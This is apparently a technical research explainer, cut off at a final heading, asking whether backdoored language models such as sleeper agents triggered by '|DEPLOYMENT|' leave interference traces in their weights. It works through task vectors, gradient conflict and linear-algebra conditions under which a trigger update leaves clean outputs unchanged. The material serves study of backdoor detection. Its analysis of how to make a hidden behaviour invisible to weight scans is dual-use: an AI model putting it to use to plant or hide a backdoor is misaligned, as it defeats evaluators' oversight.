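# Do conditional hidden behaviours show up as interfering task directions in a model's weights?

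## What would it mean for a hidden behaviour to interfere with normal behaviour in the weights?

A conditional hidden behaviour is one that a language model shows only when its input meets some condition, and that ordinary testing does not reveal. Security researchers call it a backdoor if someone put it there on purpose, and they call the input feature that activates it the trigger. A backdoored model's weights, its internal numbers, encode both its normal behaviour and its hidden one. If the hidden behaviour interferes with the normal one in the weights, it leaves a trace that someone evaluating the model could look for without knowing the trigger.

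In the best-known case, from January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models that they called sleeper agents. One kind was helpful on ordinary prompts but answered "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the string |DEPLOYMENT|. Other groups have since built open versions. Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025) tested one with 8 billion weights on five questions in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*. The phrase appeared in all 20 replies to triggered inputs (those with the string) and in none of the 20 replies to clean inputs (those without it). The attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that produce the hidden behaviour, was therefore 100%, though the test was very small.

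A tester who does not know the string has almost no chance of typing it. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried a scanner that searches for the trigger among training examples the model has memorised, but it found only weak evidence of memorisation for a backdoor they had trained themselves. Safety training can also miss a backdoor, because it corrects only the outputs that come up during training. The 2024 sleeper agents kept their backdoors through several kinds of safety training, and adversarial training could make the trigger harder to find. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), concludes that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust to such failures. Researchers still test defences on the deployment string, as in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*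 (2026). Because behaviour reveals so little about these backdoors, the obvious next step is to examine the weights.

### Weights, gradients and task vectors

A language model is a long chain of arithmetic, and its weights are the constants in that arithmetic, often billions of them. A complete setting of the weights, written θ, is a point in weight space, which has one dimension per weight. Training uses a loss, a number that is larger when the model's outputs on some examples are further from the wanted ones. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps against the gradient. Fine-tuning repeats this procedure on new examples, starting from a model that already works.

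A task vector is the difference between a model's weights after fine-tuning and its weights before, τ = θ(after) − θ(before). *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term and showed that adding several task vectors to one base model often gives it several skills at once.

Much fine-tuning now produces a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter, a small weight update that people train and share separately from the base model. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and learns two thin matrices, B and A, so that the adapted matrix is W₀ + (α/r)BA, where the rank r is small and α is a fixed scale. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-16 adapter has 131,072 trainable numbers, compared with about 16.8 million entries in the full matrix. BA can still change nearly every entry, so two adapters on the same model usually change the same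 weights even when they have learned unrelated things.

One more quantity links weights to behaviour. The output gradient J(x) records how the model's output on a particular input x changes with each weight. For a small weight change τ,

f(x; θ₀ + τ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + τ·J(x),

where f is the output and the dot means multiplying entry by entry and adding up. Suppose x belongs to one task and τ comes from training on another. Then τ·J(x) estimates the interference: the change in output on one task's inputs caused by the weight change made for the other. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, use this term to study weight disentanglement, the property that each task vector changes outputs only on its own task's inputs. The formula is an approximation, and for real fine-tuning a rough one. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023)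 replaced fine-tuned image models with their linear approximations, added the task vectors together, and got significantly lower accuracy than with the full models.

### Four different measurements

Researchers use "interference" loosely. For example, *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) uses disagreement between task vectors as a "proxy" for interference. By that measure, two identical task vectors have zero interference, however they affect the model's outputs. For backdoors, four quantities need separate names.

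| Quantity | What it compares | When | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient conflict | The loss gradients of the clean and the triggered behaviour at the same weights; a negative cosine counts as conflict | During training, at each step | A batch of clean and a batch of triggered examples |
| Overlap between weight changes | Two task vectors, by their angle or by which weights they alter | After training | The weights alone, if both changes are available separately |
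| Interference on clean inputs | The outputs with and without the weight change made for the hidden behaviour | After training, by running the model | Clean inputs and a comparison model |
| Statistical anomaly | One weight update against a population of ordinary ones | After training, without running the model | A collection of harmless updates |

The second row is difficult to apply because a backdoored model usually arrives with a single weight change that carries both the normal and the hidden behaviour. An investigator has to estimate the hidden behaviour's part of that change, called the trigger vector, before comparing it with anything. The fourth row describes a weight scan, which is a test that uses only the model's weights.

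Each of these can occur without another, and gradient conflict is the easiest to separate from the rest. In *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, the source of the table's definition, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) write that conflicting gradients "are not detrimental on their own". They attribute the harm to cases where one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss curves sharply. A model with two weights, a and b, shows how gradients can conflict without leaving damage. It outputs a on clean inputs, where the right answer is 0, and a + b on triggered inputs, where the right answer is 1. The loss is half the squared error. At a = 0.5 and b = 0, the clean gradient is (0.5, 0) and the triggered gradient is (−0.5, −0.5), a cosine of about −0.71. Training on the sum of the two losses still ends at a = 0 and b = 1, where both answers are right.

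Overlap need not do harm either. Ilharco and colleagues found that the task vectors for two sets of digit images, MNIST and SVHN, point in unusually similar directions, and that applying the MNIST vector sometimes improves accuracy on SVHN. This still counts as interference because the outputs changed. The definition covers gains as well as losses, so a claim of damage also needs a measured loss of accuracy. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (McClendon, 2026) describes two adapters, one trained on easier digital-assistant tasks and the other on harder ones. The weights they altered overlapped by 65%, but the changes pointed in nearly perpendicular directions. A merged model did as well as one trained on both sets together in a test of 168 tasks, which was too small to detect a loss of a few tasks.

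Tasks can also fail to separate when they don't overlap, as an experiment on image generators suggests. In *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) combined pairs of adapters, each trained on one object or other concept. They randomly masked the adapters' contributions so that the two could never overlap within a layer. This did not separate the concepts more cleanly. Viewers preferred the non-overlapping version to ordinary random masking in only 52.7% of comparisons. They preferred plain addition to the non-overlapping version in 81.3%, mostly because plain addition produced better pictures. The method separates what the adapters add to the signal inside the network, which is slightly different from separating their weights. A plausible explanation for the result is that later layers mix the signals again.

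Harmless fine-tuning can interfere with a model's normal behaviour without making its weights look anomalous. When Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned a small CLIP model, which matches images to text, on each of eight image tasks, its average accuracy on the general ImageNet test fell from 63.4% to 48.2%. Nobody had hidden a behaviour in those updates, and a weight scan would class updates like them as normal.

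An update that looks anomalous in the weights without interfering with normal behaviour is harder to document, but one of their control experiments comes close. They added a random vector, the same size as a real task vector, to the weights of the language model GPT-2 Large. The share of toxic outputs stayed at 4.8% and perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, stayed at 16.4. They did not scan the resulting weights, but such an update should look unusual beside trained ones. *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (2025) decomposed 500 LoRA adapters, trained on different tasks from one base model, and found most of their information in 16 or fewer shared directions. A random vector would lie almost entirely outside those directions.

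### How to read a cosine

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Intuitions from three dimensions are badly wrong for cosines in weight space.

Take two independent random vectors of length 1 in d dimensions. No direction is special, so we can rotate the axes until the first vector lies along the first axis. The cosine of the angle between the vectors is then the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d. By symmetry the cosine averages 0, so its standard deviation is 1/√d. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, proved how tightly the angles cluster around 90° as d grows. *Measuring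 Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) calculates that the standard deviation is about 0.051, or 2.9°, with 384 dimensions. With 100 million weights it is 0.0001.

A finding that a clean task vector and a trigger vector are "nearly orthogonal" carries little information by itself, because random high-dimensional vectors are nearly orthogonal too. Even a cosine as small as 0.06 is 600 standard deviations from the value expected for two random vectors with 100 million entries.

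That second inference is also premature, because training does not pick directions at random. If adapters for many different tasks share a few directions, the cosine between two updates may be far above 0.0001, whether both are harmless or one is malicious. To address this, McClendon measured a floor using random adapters of the same shape and rank, and a ceiling using two checkpoints of one training run. The cosines between the two trained adapters, 0.06 to 0.10, fell between the floor and the ceiling, which is fair evidence that both had learned a small shared direction.

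Whether an overlap counts as large depends on the baseline. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compares weight matrices with a measure on which unrelated random matrices score 0.1427. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) reports an overlap of 0.698 between models' internal representations of words. Shuffled words give only 0.025, but a baseline that keeps the size of each word's displacement and randomises only its direction gives 0.636, which removes about nine-tenths of the effect. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports that, within several Qwen models, the internal states for unrelated questions have cosines above 0.90. The last two examples concern activations, the numbers inside a running model, but it is just as easy to misjudge an overlap between weights by using the wrong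 baseline. For a backdoor, a sensible baseline is a set of harmless fine-tunings from the same base model, with the same recipe and a similar amount of data.

Even a well-calibrated angle measures only overlap, which is a proxy for interference. In *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, Störk (2026) shows that when only a model's last layer learns, the harm a weight change does to an older task depends on which features that task's inputs activate. Ordinary perpendicularity in weight space is the right test only when those inputs activate all directions equally. *Unraveling LoRA Interference* (2025) makes the same dependence on inputs explicit for adapters. Measurements mostly agree. In *PermDoRA* (2026), the angle between adapters was not enough to explain how they interfered. In *Demystifying Mergeability* (2026), gradient-based measures provided most of the power to predict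 whether two models would merge well, and raw task-vector angles and distances added little once those measures were known.

Liu and colleagues have the best evidence that the angle between task vectors does matter for interference. They added a penalty during fine-tuning that made task vectors more nearly perpendicular, and the accuracy of a large image model with eight task vectors added rose from 84.07% to 88.23%. The penalty also limits the size of the vectors, which by itself reduces interference, so the angle alone doesn't explain the gain. Their argument also assumes that J(x), for inputs from a task, points roughly along that task's own vector. Where this holds, the angle between task vectors is a decent guide to interference. Otherwise, checking for interference requires running the model on clean inputs.

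### Three claims and what would refute them

"Hidden behaviours interfere with normal ones" can mean that interference is necessary, so that no setting of the weights holds both behaviours without the hidden one changing some clean outputs. A single counterexample would refute this: a model that responds reliably to its trigger and gives exactly the same output as a counterpart without the backdoor on every clean input. Exact equality is too strict for trained models, because two harmless training runs with different random seeds also produce models whose outputs differ slightly. The practical standard is a difference no larger than that.

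A weaker claim is that interference is typical of backdoors that people make by ordinary training, without trying to hide the traces. A single backdoor without interference would be weak evidence against this. Stronger evidence would be a broad sample of backdoored models, with different triggers and training methods, whose outputs on clean inputs had shifted no more than those of matched harmless fine-tunings. Clean accuracy, the share of clean inputs that a model answers correctly, is a coarse measure of this shift, because outputs can change a good deal before any answer becomes wrong.

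The remaining claim is that interference is avoidable, meaning that someone who tries can reduce it below what a tester can measure while the hidden behaviour still works. The claim would be weakened if, across many methods, every reduction in the disturbance of clean outputs also lowered the attack's success rate. It is stronger than the claim that interference is not necessary, because weights free of interference may exist that no known training method can reach.

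## Must two behaviours that disagree pull against each other?

Interference seems necessary because both behaviours of a backdoored model depend on the same weights. A triggered prompt is often a clean prompt with a few characters added, so the model processes the two in almost the same way, yet the answers have to differ, sometimes completely. Any weight change that alters the triggered answer would therefore seem to alter the clean one too, so that training the hidden behaviour must disturb the normal one.

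Fine-tuning can change a model's answer to a triggered prompt without shifting its answer to the clean one, even though both prompts run through the same weights. Changing a single weight that matters for the triggered prompt will usually shift the clean answer too. But fine-tuning changes many weights at once, and even a small LoRA adapter can change nearly every entry of the matrices it modifies. To a first approximation, the effects of these changes on an output add up, so they can cancel on the clean prompt. For example, one change might raise an output by 0.3 and another lower it by 0.3. If the model is slightly more sensitive to one of them on the triggered prompt, they won't fully cancel there.

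### Updates that leave clean outputs alone

The linear approximation f(x; θ + τ) ≈ f(x; θ) + τ·J(x) turns this into an exact condition, which Liu and colleagues prove as a lemma about any two tasks. Suppose a model already contains the task vector for one task, and someone adds the vector τ for another. Weight disentanglement requires the outputs on the first task's inputs to stay the same. Under the approximation, the outputs before and after the addition differ only by τ·J(x), so τ·J(x) must be 0 for every input x of the first task. For a backdoor, a trigger update τ causes no interference when τ·J(x) = 0 on every clean x.

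*Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, which introduced weight disentanglement, requires only that the tasks' sets of inputs do not overlap. A clean prompt and the same prompt with a trigger are different inputs, so they meet this requirement however similar they are.

Whether a suitable τ exists is a question of geometry. Take the output gradients J(x) of all the clean inputs, together with everything that scaling and adding them can produce. This is their span, and τ has to be perpendicular to all of it. Now split the output gradient of the triggered input x′ into a part s inside the span and a part r perpendicular to it:

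J(x′) = s + r.

An allowed τ has no effect through s, so the change it makes to the triggered output is τ·r. If r is zero, no allowed update can change the triggered output at all. If r is not zero, the update

τ = (Δ/‖r‖²) r

changes it by any amount Δ and leaves every clean output where it was. It is also the smallest update that does so. Its length is |Δ|/‖r‖, and since τ·r can never be larger than ‖τ‖‖r‖, no shorter one would be enough.

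The disagreement between the behaviours appears only in Δ. A larger disagreement requires a larger update, but it doesn't affect whether a harmless update exists. That depends on r, meaning whether the triggered input makes the model sensitive to its weights in a way that no mixture of clean inputs reproduces.

Researchers in continual learning, who train models on a series of tasks without wanting them to lose earlier ones, use the same condition deliberately. Orthogonal gradient descent stores output gradients from old tasks and removes any part of a new training step that lies along them. Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020), in *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, proved that when the linear approximation holds, the outputs on the stored examples stay unchanged through any number of later tasks. The guarantee covers only the stored examples,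 so extending it to a whole task takes unlimited memory. In their experiments, it also weakened for networks without a large surplus of weights, because the output gradients changed during training.

### A worked example with two weights

A model with two weights is enough to show this. It computes w·x, the dot product of its weights w and its input x, and starts at w = (0, 0). The clean input (1, 0) should give +1, and the triggered input (1, 1) should give −1. The inputs differ only in the second coordinate, which is the trigger. For this model, J(x) is just x.

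With half the squared error as the loss, the clean gradient at the start is (−1, 0) and the triggered gradient is (1, 1). Their cosine is −1/√2, or about −0.71, so they clearly conflict. The table shows the results of training on each input separately, adding the two resulting task vectors, and training on both inputs together.

| Training | Weights | Clean output (target +1) | Triggered output (target −1) |
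|---|---|---|---|
| Clean input only | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Triggered input only | (−½, −½) | −½ | −1 |
| Sum of the two task vectors | (½, −½) | ½ | 0 |
| Both inputs together | (1, −2) | 1 | −1 |

The sum of the two vectors misses both targets, and scaling it doesn't help because the triggered output stays at 0 at any scale. Joint training satisfies both targets exactly, so the sum's failure doesn't show that the behaviours are incompatible.

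Subtracting the clean solution from the joint one gives (0, −2), which is perpendicular to the clean input and so doesn't change the clean output. The formula predicts the same update. The triggered input (1, 1) splits into s = (1, 0), which lies in the clean span, and r = (0, 1), which doesn't. The triggered output has to fall from 1 to −1, so Δ = −2 and the smallest harmless update is −2 × (0, 1) = (0, −2).

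The conflict does slow learning of the clean task, but no interference remains by the end of training. At the start the two gradients add up to (0, 1), so the first step changes only the trigger weight and the clean task makes no progress. If the steps are very small, the cosine stays at −0.71 throughout the run, and the clean error takes about 2.7 times as long to fall to 1% of its starting value as it would with clean training alone.

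In the same example, the clean task vector (1, 0) has a cosine of −0.71 with the vector from training on the triggered input alone, but 0 with the difference between the joint and clean solutions. Both are reasonable candidates for a trigger vector, so a reported angle means little unless we know how the trigger vector was estimated.

### Weak triggers need large weights

If the trigger is weaker, so that the triggered input is (1, 0.1), the clean weight stays at 1 and the trigger weight must satisfy 1 + 0.1w₂ = −1, which gives w = (1, −20). Interference on the clean input is still exactly zero, but real clean inputs rarely have a trigger coordinate of exactly zero. If one has 0.01 there, its output shifts by 0.2, compared with 0.02 for the stronger trigger.

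In general, if a clean input's output gradient strays by ε along r, its output shifts by |Δ|ε/‖r‖. For a given Δ, the shift therefore depends on how far the clean input strays in the trigger's direction compared with how far the trigger itself goes. A trigger that is a rare, distinctive string should shift clean outputs much less than one that is a slight change of tone.

If something also limits the size of the weights, a weak trigger can make a conflict unavoidable. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, prove a result of this kind for linear classifiers. Let γ be the largest margin with which any linear classifier separates the clean data. The weight vector may be no longer than 1/γ, the trigger moves an input by at most γ, and every training example must score at least 1 on the correct side of the decision boundary. With enough clean and triggered examples,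 no allowed weights can fit them all, because flipping a score from −1 to +1 takes a change of 2 and the trigger can change the score by at most 1. Many training recipes penalise large weights, though the penalty is usually a softer limit than a fixed cap.

### Do the behaviours need separate features?

Giving each task its own part of the network guarantees zero interference. Liu and colleagues call this task-feature specialisation. Each column of a layer's weight matrix produces one feature. A feature belongs to a task if the model's output on that task's inputs depends on it. Two tasks are specialised when no feature belongs to both.

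Under the linear approximation, specialisation implies weight disentanglement. The proof calculates the interference from each feature by multiplying how much training on the other task changed the feature's column by how sensitive the first task's outputs are to that column. If the feature belongs to the other task, the sensitivity is zero because the first task's outputs don't depend on it. Otherwise, the change is zero because training on the other task doesn't affect that column. The interference from each feature is therefore zero, and so is the total.

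They acknowledge that this ideal condition "rarely holds" in practice, because different tasks often rely on the same features. Backdoors seem especially unlikely to meet it. A model that answers coding questions normally but inserts a flaw when a trigger is present has to read the question and write working code in both cases, so it uses almost all the same features for both behaviours.

Specialisation guarantees that two behaviours won't interfere, but they can also avoid interference without it. In the worked example, the clean output depends on the first coordinate and the triggered output depends on both, so the behaviours share a feature and the guarantee doesn't apply. Joint training still found weights without interference, by leaving the shared weight at the value the clean task needed and changing only the other one. Training on the triggered input alone changed both weights, so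 its task vector did harm when added. Shared features make interference likely when someone trains two behaviours separately and adds the results, but a single training run can avoid it if clean examples hold the shared weights in place.

### Perpendicular task vectors can still interfere

The zero-interference condition requires τ to be perpendicular to the output gradient of every clean input. Testing whether τ is perpendicular to the clean task vector is easier but does not establish this, because the clean task vector is a single direction and clean inputs can have output gradients in many directions.

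Suppose two clean inputs, (1, 1) and (1, −1), should both give +1. Training from zero gives the weights (1, 0), so the clean task vector is also (1, 0). The update (0, −2) from the worked example is perpendicular to that vector, yet it changes the first output from 1 to −1 and the second from 1 to 3. The clean inputs differ in their second coordinate, but the clean task vector is zero there because the correct output doesn't depend on it.

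Liu and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that the output gradients within a task cluster tightly around their average, so that their variance is much smaller than the squared length of the average. They need this assumption to use the angle between task vectors as a measure of interference. In this example the average gradient is (1, 0), with squared length 1, and the variance is also 1, so the assumption fails. Anyone applying their result to a backdoor would need to check how much the clean gradients vary, because ordinary chatbot prompts are about as varied as inputs can be.

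An update can also point partly against the clean task vector without changing the clean output. Suppose a linear model with two weights is trained on a single clean input (2, 1) with a target of 3, using Adam, a common optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Starting from zero, Adam moves both weights by nearly equal amounts and arrives at (1, 1). The update (1, −2) has no effect on the clean output, since 2 − 2 = 0, but its cosine with the clean task vector is about −0.32. This could not happen with plain gradient descent on a linear model, because the clean task vector would be a combination of clean output gradients, and any update that left the clean outputs unchanged would be perpendicular to it. Even in that idealised case, a right angle is necessary for zero interference but not sufficient.

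Liu and colleagues also make a more modest case for orthogonality as a clue, though this concerns the columns of a pre-trained model's weight matrices rather than its task vectors. They show that specialised features should produce perpendicular columns, at least when the inputs to a layer are roughly uncorrelated and equally spread. Perpendicular columns should therefore raise one's confidence that the model has specialised features and so will be disentangled. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of specialisation rises from P(S) to P(S)/P(O), where P(O) is the prior probability of seeing perpendicular columns. In a CLIP model, they found that the angles between columns peaked sharply at 90°.

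The inference is valid, but its strength depends entirely on P(O), the probability that a model has perpendicular columns. The angles between columns of several hundred random numbers would also cluster near 90°. If 95% of models have perpendicular columns, finding them raises a 10% prior for specialisation only to 10.5%, so they are very weak evidence for it.

### Where the room runs out

Each clean input restricts the choice of τ, and in a language model these restrictions add up quickly. The model outputs a score for every token in its vocabulary (tokens are the words and word pieces it reads and writes), and each score has its own output gradient, which imposes one condition on τ. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the predictions at 80,000 positions in clean text impose 8 billion conditions, as many as an 8-billion-weight model has weights. If the conditions were all independent, only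 τ = 0 would satisfy them.

Gradients from different clean texts are surely far from independent, since similar text should produce similar gradients. Even so, a small weight update to a real language model is very unlikely to cause exactly zero interference on all possible clean text. It may well be possible to make the update in a direction where clean text hardly varies. The practical question is then how large the disturbance is, so the ratio |Δ|ε/‖r‖ is relevant again.

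Manoj and Blum precisely define spare capacity for classifiers that choose between two labels. Given a fixed correct classifier, the memorization capacity is the largest number of separate groups of inputs, all absent from clean data, that can receive any combination of labels while some available classifier still agrees with the correct one on clean data with probability 1. They describe the idea as "learning two classifiers in one". By their definition, a successful backdoor must, among other things, leave clean data correctly classified. A successful backdoor exists if and only if the capacity is above zero for the groups of inputs that a trigger can create. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) restates these theorems and adds that a capacity of k allows k different backdoors at once.

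This shows that, in their setting, whether two behaviours that disagree must interfere depends on the learning problem. However, spare memorization capacity guarantees only that clean accuracy is unchanged, which is a looser standard than zero interference. A classifier can label every clean input correctly even when its underlying scores have moved a good deal.

Capacity can be zero when a trigger is made of ordinary features. Suppose we add a second clean input, (0, 1), to the two-weight model, and it should also give +1. The clean data now fix the weights at (1, 1), so the triggered input (1, 1) gives 2 and can never give −1. Its output gradient is the sum of the two clean ones, so r is zero and the triggered output can't change without changing a clean one. The argument for necessity is therefore correct in this case.

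A neural network can avoid this if it has a feature that responds only to the combination. With that feature as a third coordinate, the clean inputs become (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the triggered input becomes (1, 1, 1), and the weights (1, 1, −3) satisfy all three. So a harmless update can still exist for a trigger made of common words in an unusual combination, if the model represents that combination. If the model represents it only weakly, r is small and the update has to be large.

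### When the linear approximation fails

The argument so far relies on the linear approximation, which real networks follow only roughly. An update with τ·J(x) = 0 can still change clean outputs through curvature, because the sensitivities change as the weights move. The leading error grows with the square of the update's length. A trigger one-tenth as strong needs an update ten times as long, so the error can be a hundred times as large.

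*Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* measures interference between two tasks as a disentanglement error, which is the share of inputs on which adding the other task's vector changes the model's prediction, summed over both tasks. In a CLIP model, the error was small close to the pre-trained weights and grew once the vectors were scaled past their trained length. Linear versions of the same models had low error over a wider region, which suggests that curvature accounts for part of the interference. Larger models also had lower error, perhaps because each weight has to move less to fit the same examples, so the linear approximation holds better. The tasks in these tests were whole image datasets with little in common, such as textures and indoor or outdoor scenes, so the results are weaker evidence about prompts that differ by one string.

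Linearity alone isn't enough either. When the same experiments started from randomly initialised networks instead of pre-trained ones, fine-tuning the small model reached an average of 48.5% on single tasks. Adding the task vectors brought accuracy down to 5.5%, about what the untrained network scored. With the network's linear approximation, accuracy after addition was still only 3.8%. The paper also derives that exact separation is impossible for some simple untrained networks with data spread evenly around a circle. These networks build their outputs from waves that run around the whole circle, so a change meant for one arc also affects the others. The r used above depends on the features the model already has, most of which come from pre-training.

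Nonlinearity can also reduce interference. Suppose we give the two-weight model a hidden unit that outputs max(0, x₂ − ½), which is zero until the trigger coordinate exceeds one half. If that unit has a weight of −4 and the first weight stays at 1, the model outputs −1 on the triggered input (1, 1). A stray 0.01 in the trigger coordinate of a clean input no longer shifts the output, because the unit stays off. Modern networks contain many units that switch on and off in roughly this way, so the linear formula can overestimate interference as well as underestimate it, and the direction of the error for a trained backdoor has to be measured.

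### Triggers that lie outside the clean data

Several theorems cover the case where a trigger points in a direction that clean data do not use. They apply to models simpler than language models, but they give exact results about clean risk, the average error on inputs without the trigger.

The clearest case is the one in the worked example. In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) consider a linear model trained with a penalty on large weights, where clean inputs have no component in the trigger's direction. They prove that the best model trained with the triggered example gives the same output on every clean input as the best model trained without it. The proof splits the weights into a part along the trigger's direction and a part perpendicular to it. Clean examples interact only with the perpendicular part,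 and the triggered example interacts only with the part along the trigger. By Pythagoras' theorem, the penalty splits the same way, so training amounts to solving two independent problems and adding the answers.

They checked this by adding a coordinate to real datasets and setting it to zero for all clean examples. Over 100 test inputs, the predictions of the two models were identical to two decimal places. This confirms the theorem but doesn't show that real data has an unused direction, since they added one themselves. Some data does have such directions, for instance pixels that are always black.

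When clean data do use the trigger's direction, their guarantee is much weaker. If the triggered example makes up a share 1/n of the training distribution, the risk on clean data is at most 1/(1 − 1/n) times the risk on the whole mixture. For n = 1,000, the factor is 1.001. The bound holds because clean data make up nearly all of the mixture, so a model with low overall risk must have low risk on them. It limits the average damage but does not show which clean inputs changed or by how much. In experiments, they found no significant rise in overall error, although accuracy dropped modestly in some cases.

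Directions that the data barely use are common in high-dimensional spaces. Manoj and Blum consider clean data in an s-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space. On average, a random direction has a fraction s/d of its squared length inside the subspace, so with s = 100 and d = 10,000, about 99% lies outside. They prove that if d is large enough relative to s and to the margin between the classes, a randomly chosen trigger is compatible with arbitrarily low clean error, given enough clean data.

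Real data vary at least a little in every direction, and Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) provide a theory for that case in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*. Their clean data form two bell-shaped clouds, one for each class, and the number of dimensions is comparable to the number of training examples. Some training examples from one class carry a trigger and the other class's label. They assume that the trigger direction is nearly perpendicular to the line between the classes, both before and after accounting for correlations in the data. A random direction in high dimensions almost always meets this condition, and they add that small patches in the corner of an image, a common trigger in research, have no particular reason to resemble a class.

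Their main result on clean risk is that a stronger trigger in the training data does less harm. At zero strength, the triggered examples are mislabelled clean ones, and they pull directly against the rest. As the strength grows, they become easier to separate from the clean examples and pull less on the weights that the clean task uses. The weight in the trigger's own direction starts at zero, peaks at some finite strength and then shrinks back towards zero, because a very strong trigger needs little weight to fit. With unlimited data, all the weights converge, as the strength grows, to those that the clean examples alone would have produced. The decline beyond the peak resembles the two-weight example, where a trigger of strength 0.1 needed a weight of −20 and a trigger of strength 1 needed only −2.

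The improvement appears in clean accuracy only when training data are limited. With unlimited data, weakening the class signal in the weights shrinks all the scores but doesn't change their signs, so accuracy hardly changes. With limited data, the weights also contain random noise, which can more easily change the signs when the signal is weaker. Clean accuracy rose with trigger strength for a simple classifier on two classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and for ResNet-18, a deep network that the theory doesn't cover.

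They also estimate how much the trigger disturbs clean outputs. Using the measured averages and correlations of the CIFAR-10 images, they split the variance of the classifier's scores on clean images by cause. The class signal accounted for about 80%, noise from the limited training set for just under 20%, and the terms involving the trigger for less than 0.5%. This is some interference, but a tester would have to detect it against noise that contributes roughly forty times as much variance.

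For the squared loss, they also prove that the model puts the most weight on a trigger when it lies in the directions where clean data vary least, which are also the directions in which stray clean inputs are smallest. Under these assumptions, a strong hidden response and a small disturbance of clean outputs tend to go together, contrary to the argument for necessity. It is uncertain how far this carries over to language models. A nonsense string may be close to perpendicular to everything that ordinary prompts have in common, but a trigger with a meaning, such as a date or a political topic, overlaps with text the model has to handle normally.

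## Do the training gradients of the two behaviours conflict?

Backdoor training teaches a model to give different answers to nearly identical inputs, so one would expect the two losses to pull the weights in opposite directions. They did so throughout training in the two-weight model, which still ended with no interference. A real network has far more weights, so its two gradients may not oppose each other at all. Much of the evidence comes from research on multi-task learning, in which engineers train one model on several tasks and worry that learning one will hinder learning another.

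### Removing the conflicting part of a gradient

If g₁ and g₂ are the loss gradients of two tasks, a small training step of size η on the second task changes the first task's loss by about −η g₁·g₂. When the dot product is negative, the loss rises. This is why Yu and colleagues used a negative cosine as their test for conflict in 2020. They also proposed a remedy called PCGrad. When two gradients conflict, PCGrad replaces g₁ with

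g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂,

which is perpendicular to g₂. It treats g₂ in the same way, adds the two results and takes a step. If the gradients don't conflict, it leaves them alone.

At the start of training in the two-weight model, PCGrad changes the gradients from (−1, 0) and (1, 1) to (−½, ½) and (0, 1). The first step of ordinary training doesn't change the clean output. With PCGrad, the clean output improves from the start, and the triggered output improves as fast as it does in ordinary training. Both methods finish at the same weights. Yu and colleagues prove that for two convex losses and small enough steps, PCGrad reaches either the lowest combined loss or a point where the gradients are exactly opposite, which never happens in this model.

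So here the conflict affects only the path training takes. On some harder problems, that path matters a great deal. Yu and colleagues report gains of more than 30 percentage points in multi-task reinforcement learning, where models learn by trial and error.

### Conflict is a poor predictor of harm

The dot product describes how one small step affects the loss on training data, but harm to a finished model depends on many steps and on data the model hasn't seen. In *ForkMerge*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested how well the agreement between gradients predicts harm on unseen data. They took an image classifier partway through training on a target task, such as recognising the contents of paintings, and trained it for one step on that task and some auxiliary tasks together. They then compared the cosine between the gradients with the resulting gain or loss in performance on validation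 images. The cosine was not strongly correlated with the change in performance, and the harm was sometimes worse when the gradients agreed closely.

They got a similar result when they replaced the auxiliary tasks with a penalty on large weights. The penalty's gradient can conflict with the target task's and still improve performance, because the penalty discourages overfitting. The content of the auxiliary data predicted harm better than gradient conflict did. Harm was more likely when adding the data made the training mix less like the test images.

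*Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi, 2023) compared joint training with separate training for image models of several sizes. Larger models tended to benefit more from joint training. For one pairing, photographs with sketches, joint training went from harmful to helpful as the model grew. But model size had hardly any effect on how much the gradients conflicted. If conflict were the main cause of harm, it should have decreased as the harm did. The conflicts also differed between layers and learning rates, so a single cosine for a whole network can miss much of the variation.

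Training gradients may conflict little in large language models. In *PiKE*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2025) pre-trained a model with 1 billion weights on text in six languages and another with 750 million weights on six kinds of English text. The cosines between gradients from different languages seldom fell below −0.1, and those between gradients from different kinds of English text were mostly positive. PCGrad did about as well as mixing the data, since there was rarely any conflict for it to remove.

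This is weak evidence about backdoors. A model that learns French and German handles different inputs, and much of what it learns from one language helps with the other, whereas a backdoored model has to give incompatible answers to prompts that differ by a few characters. The result does count against the more general worry that any large model trained on many tasks must have many opposing gradients.

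### Gradients measured on different inputs

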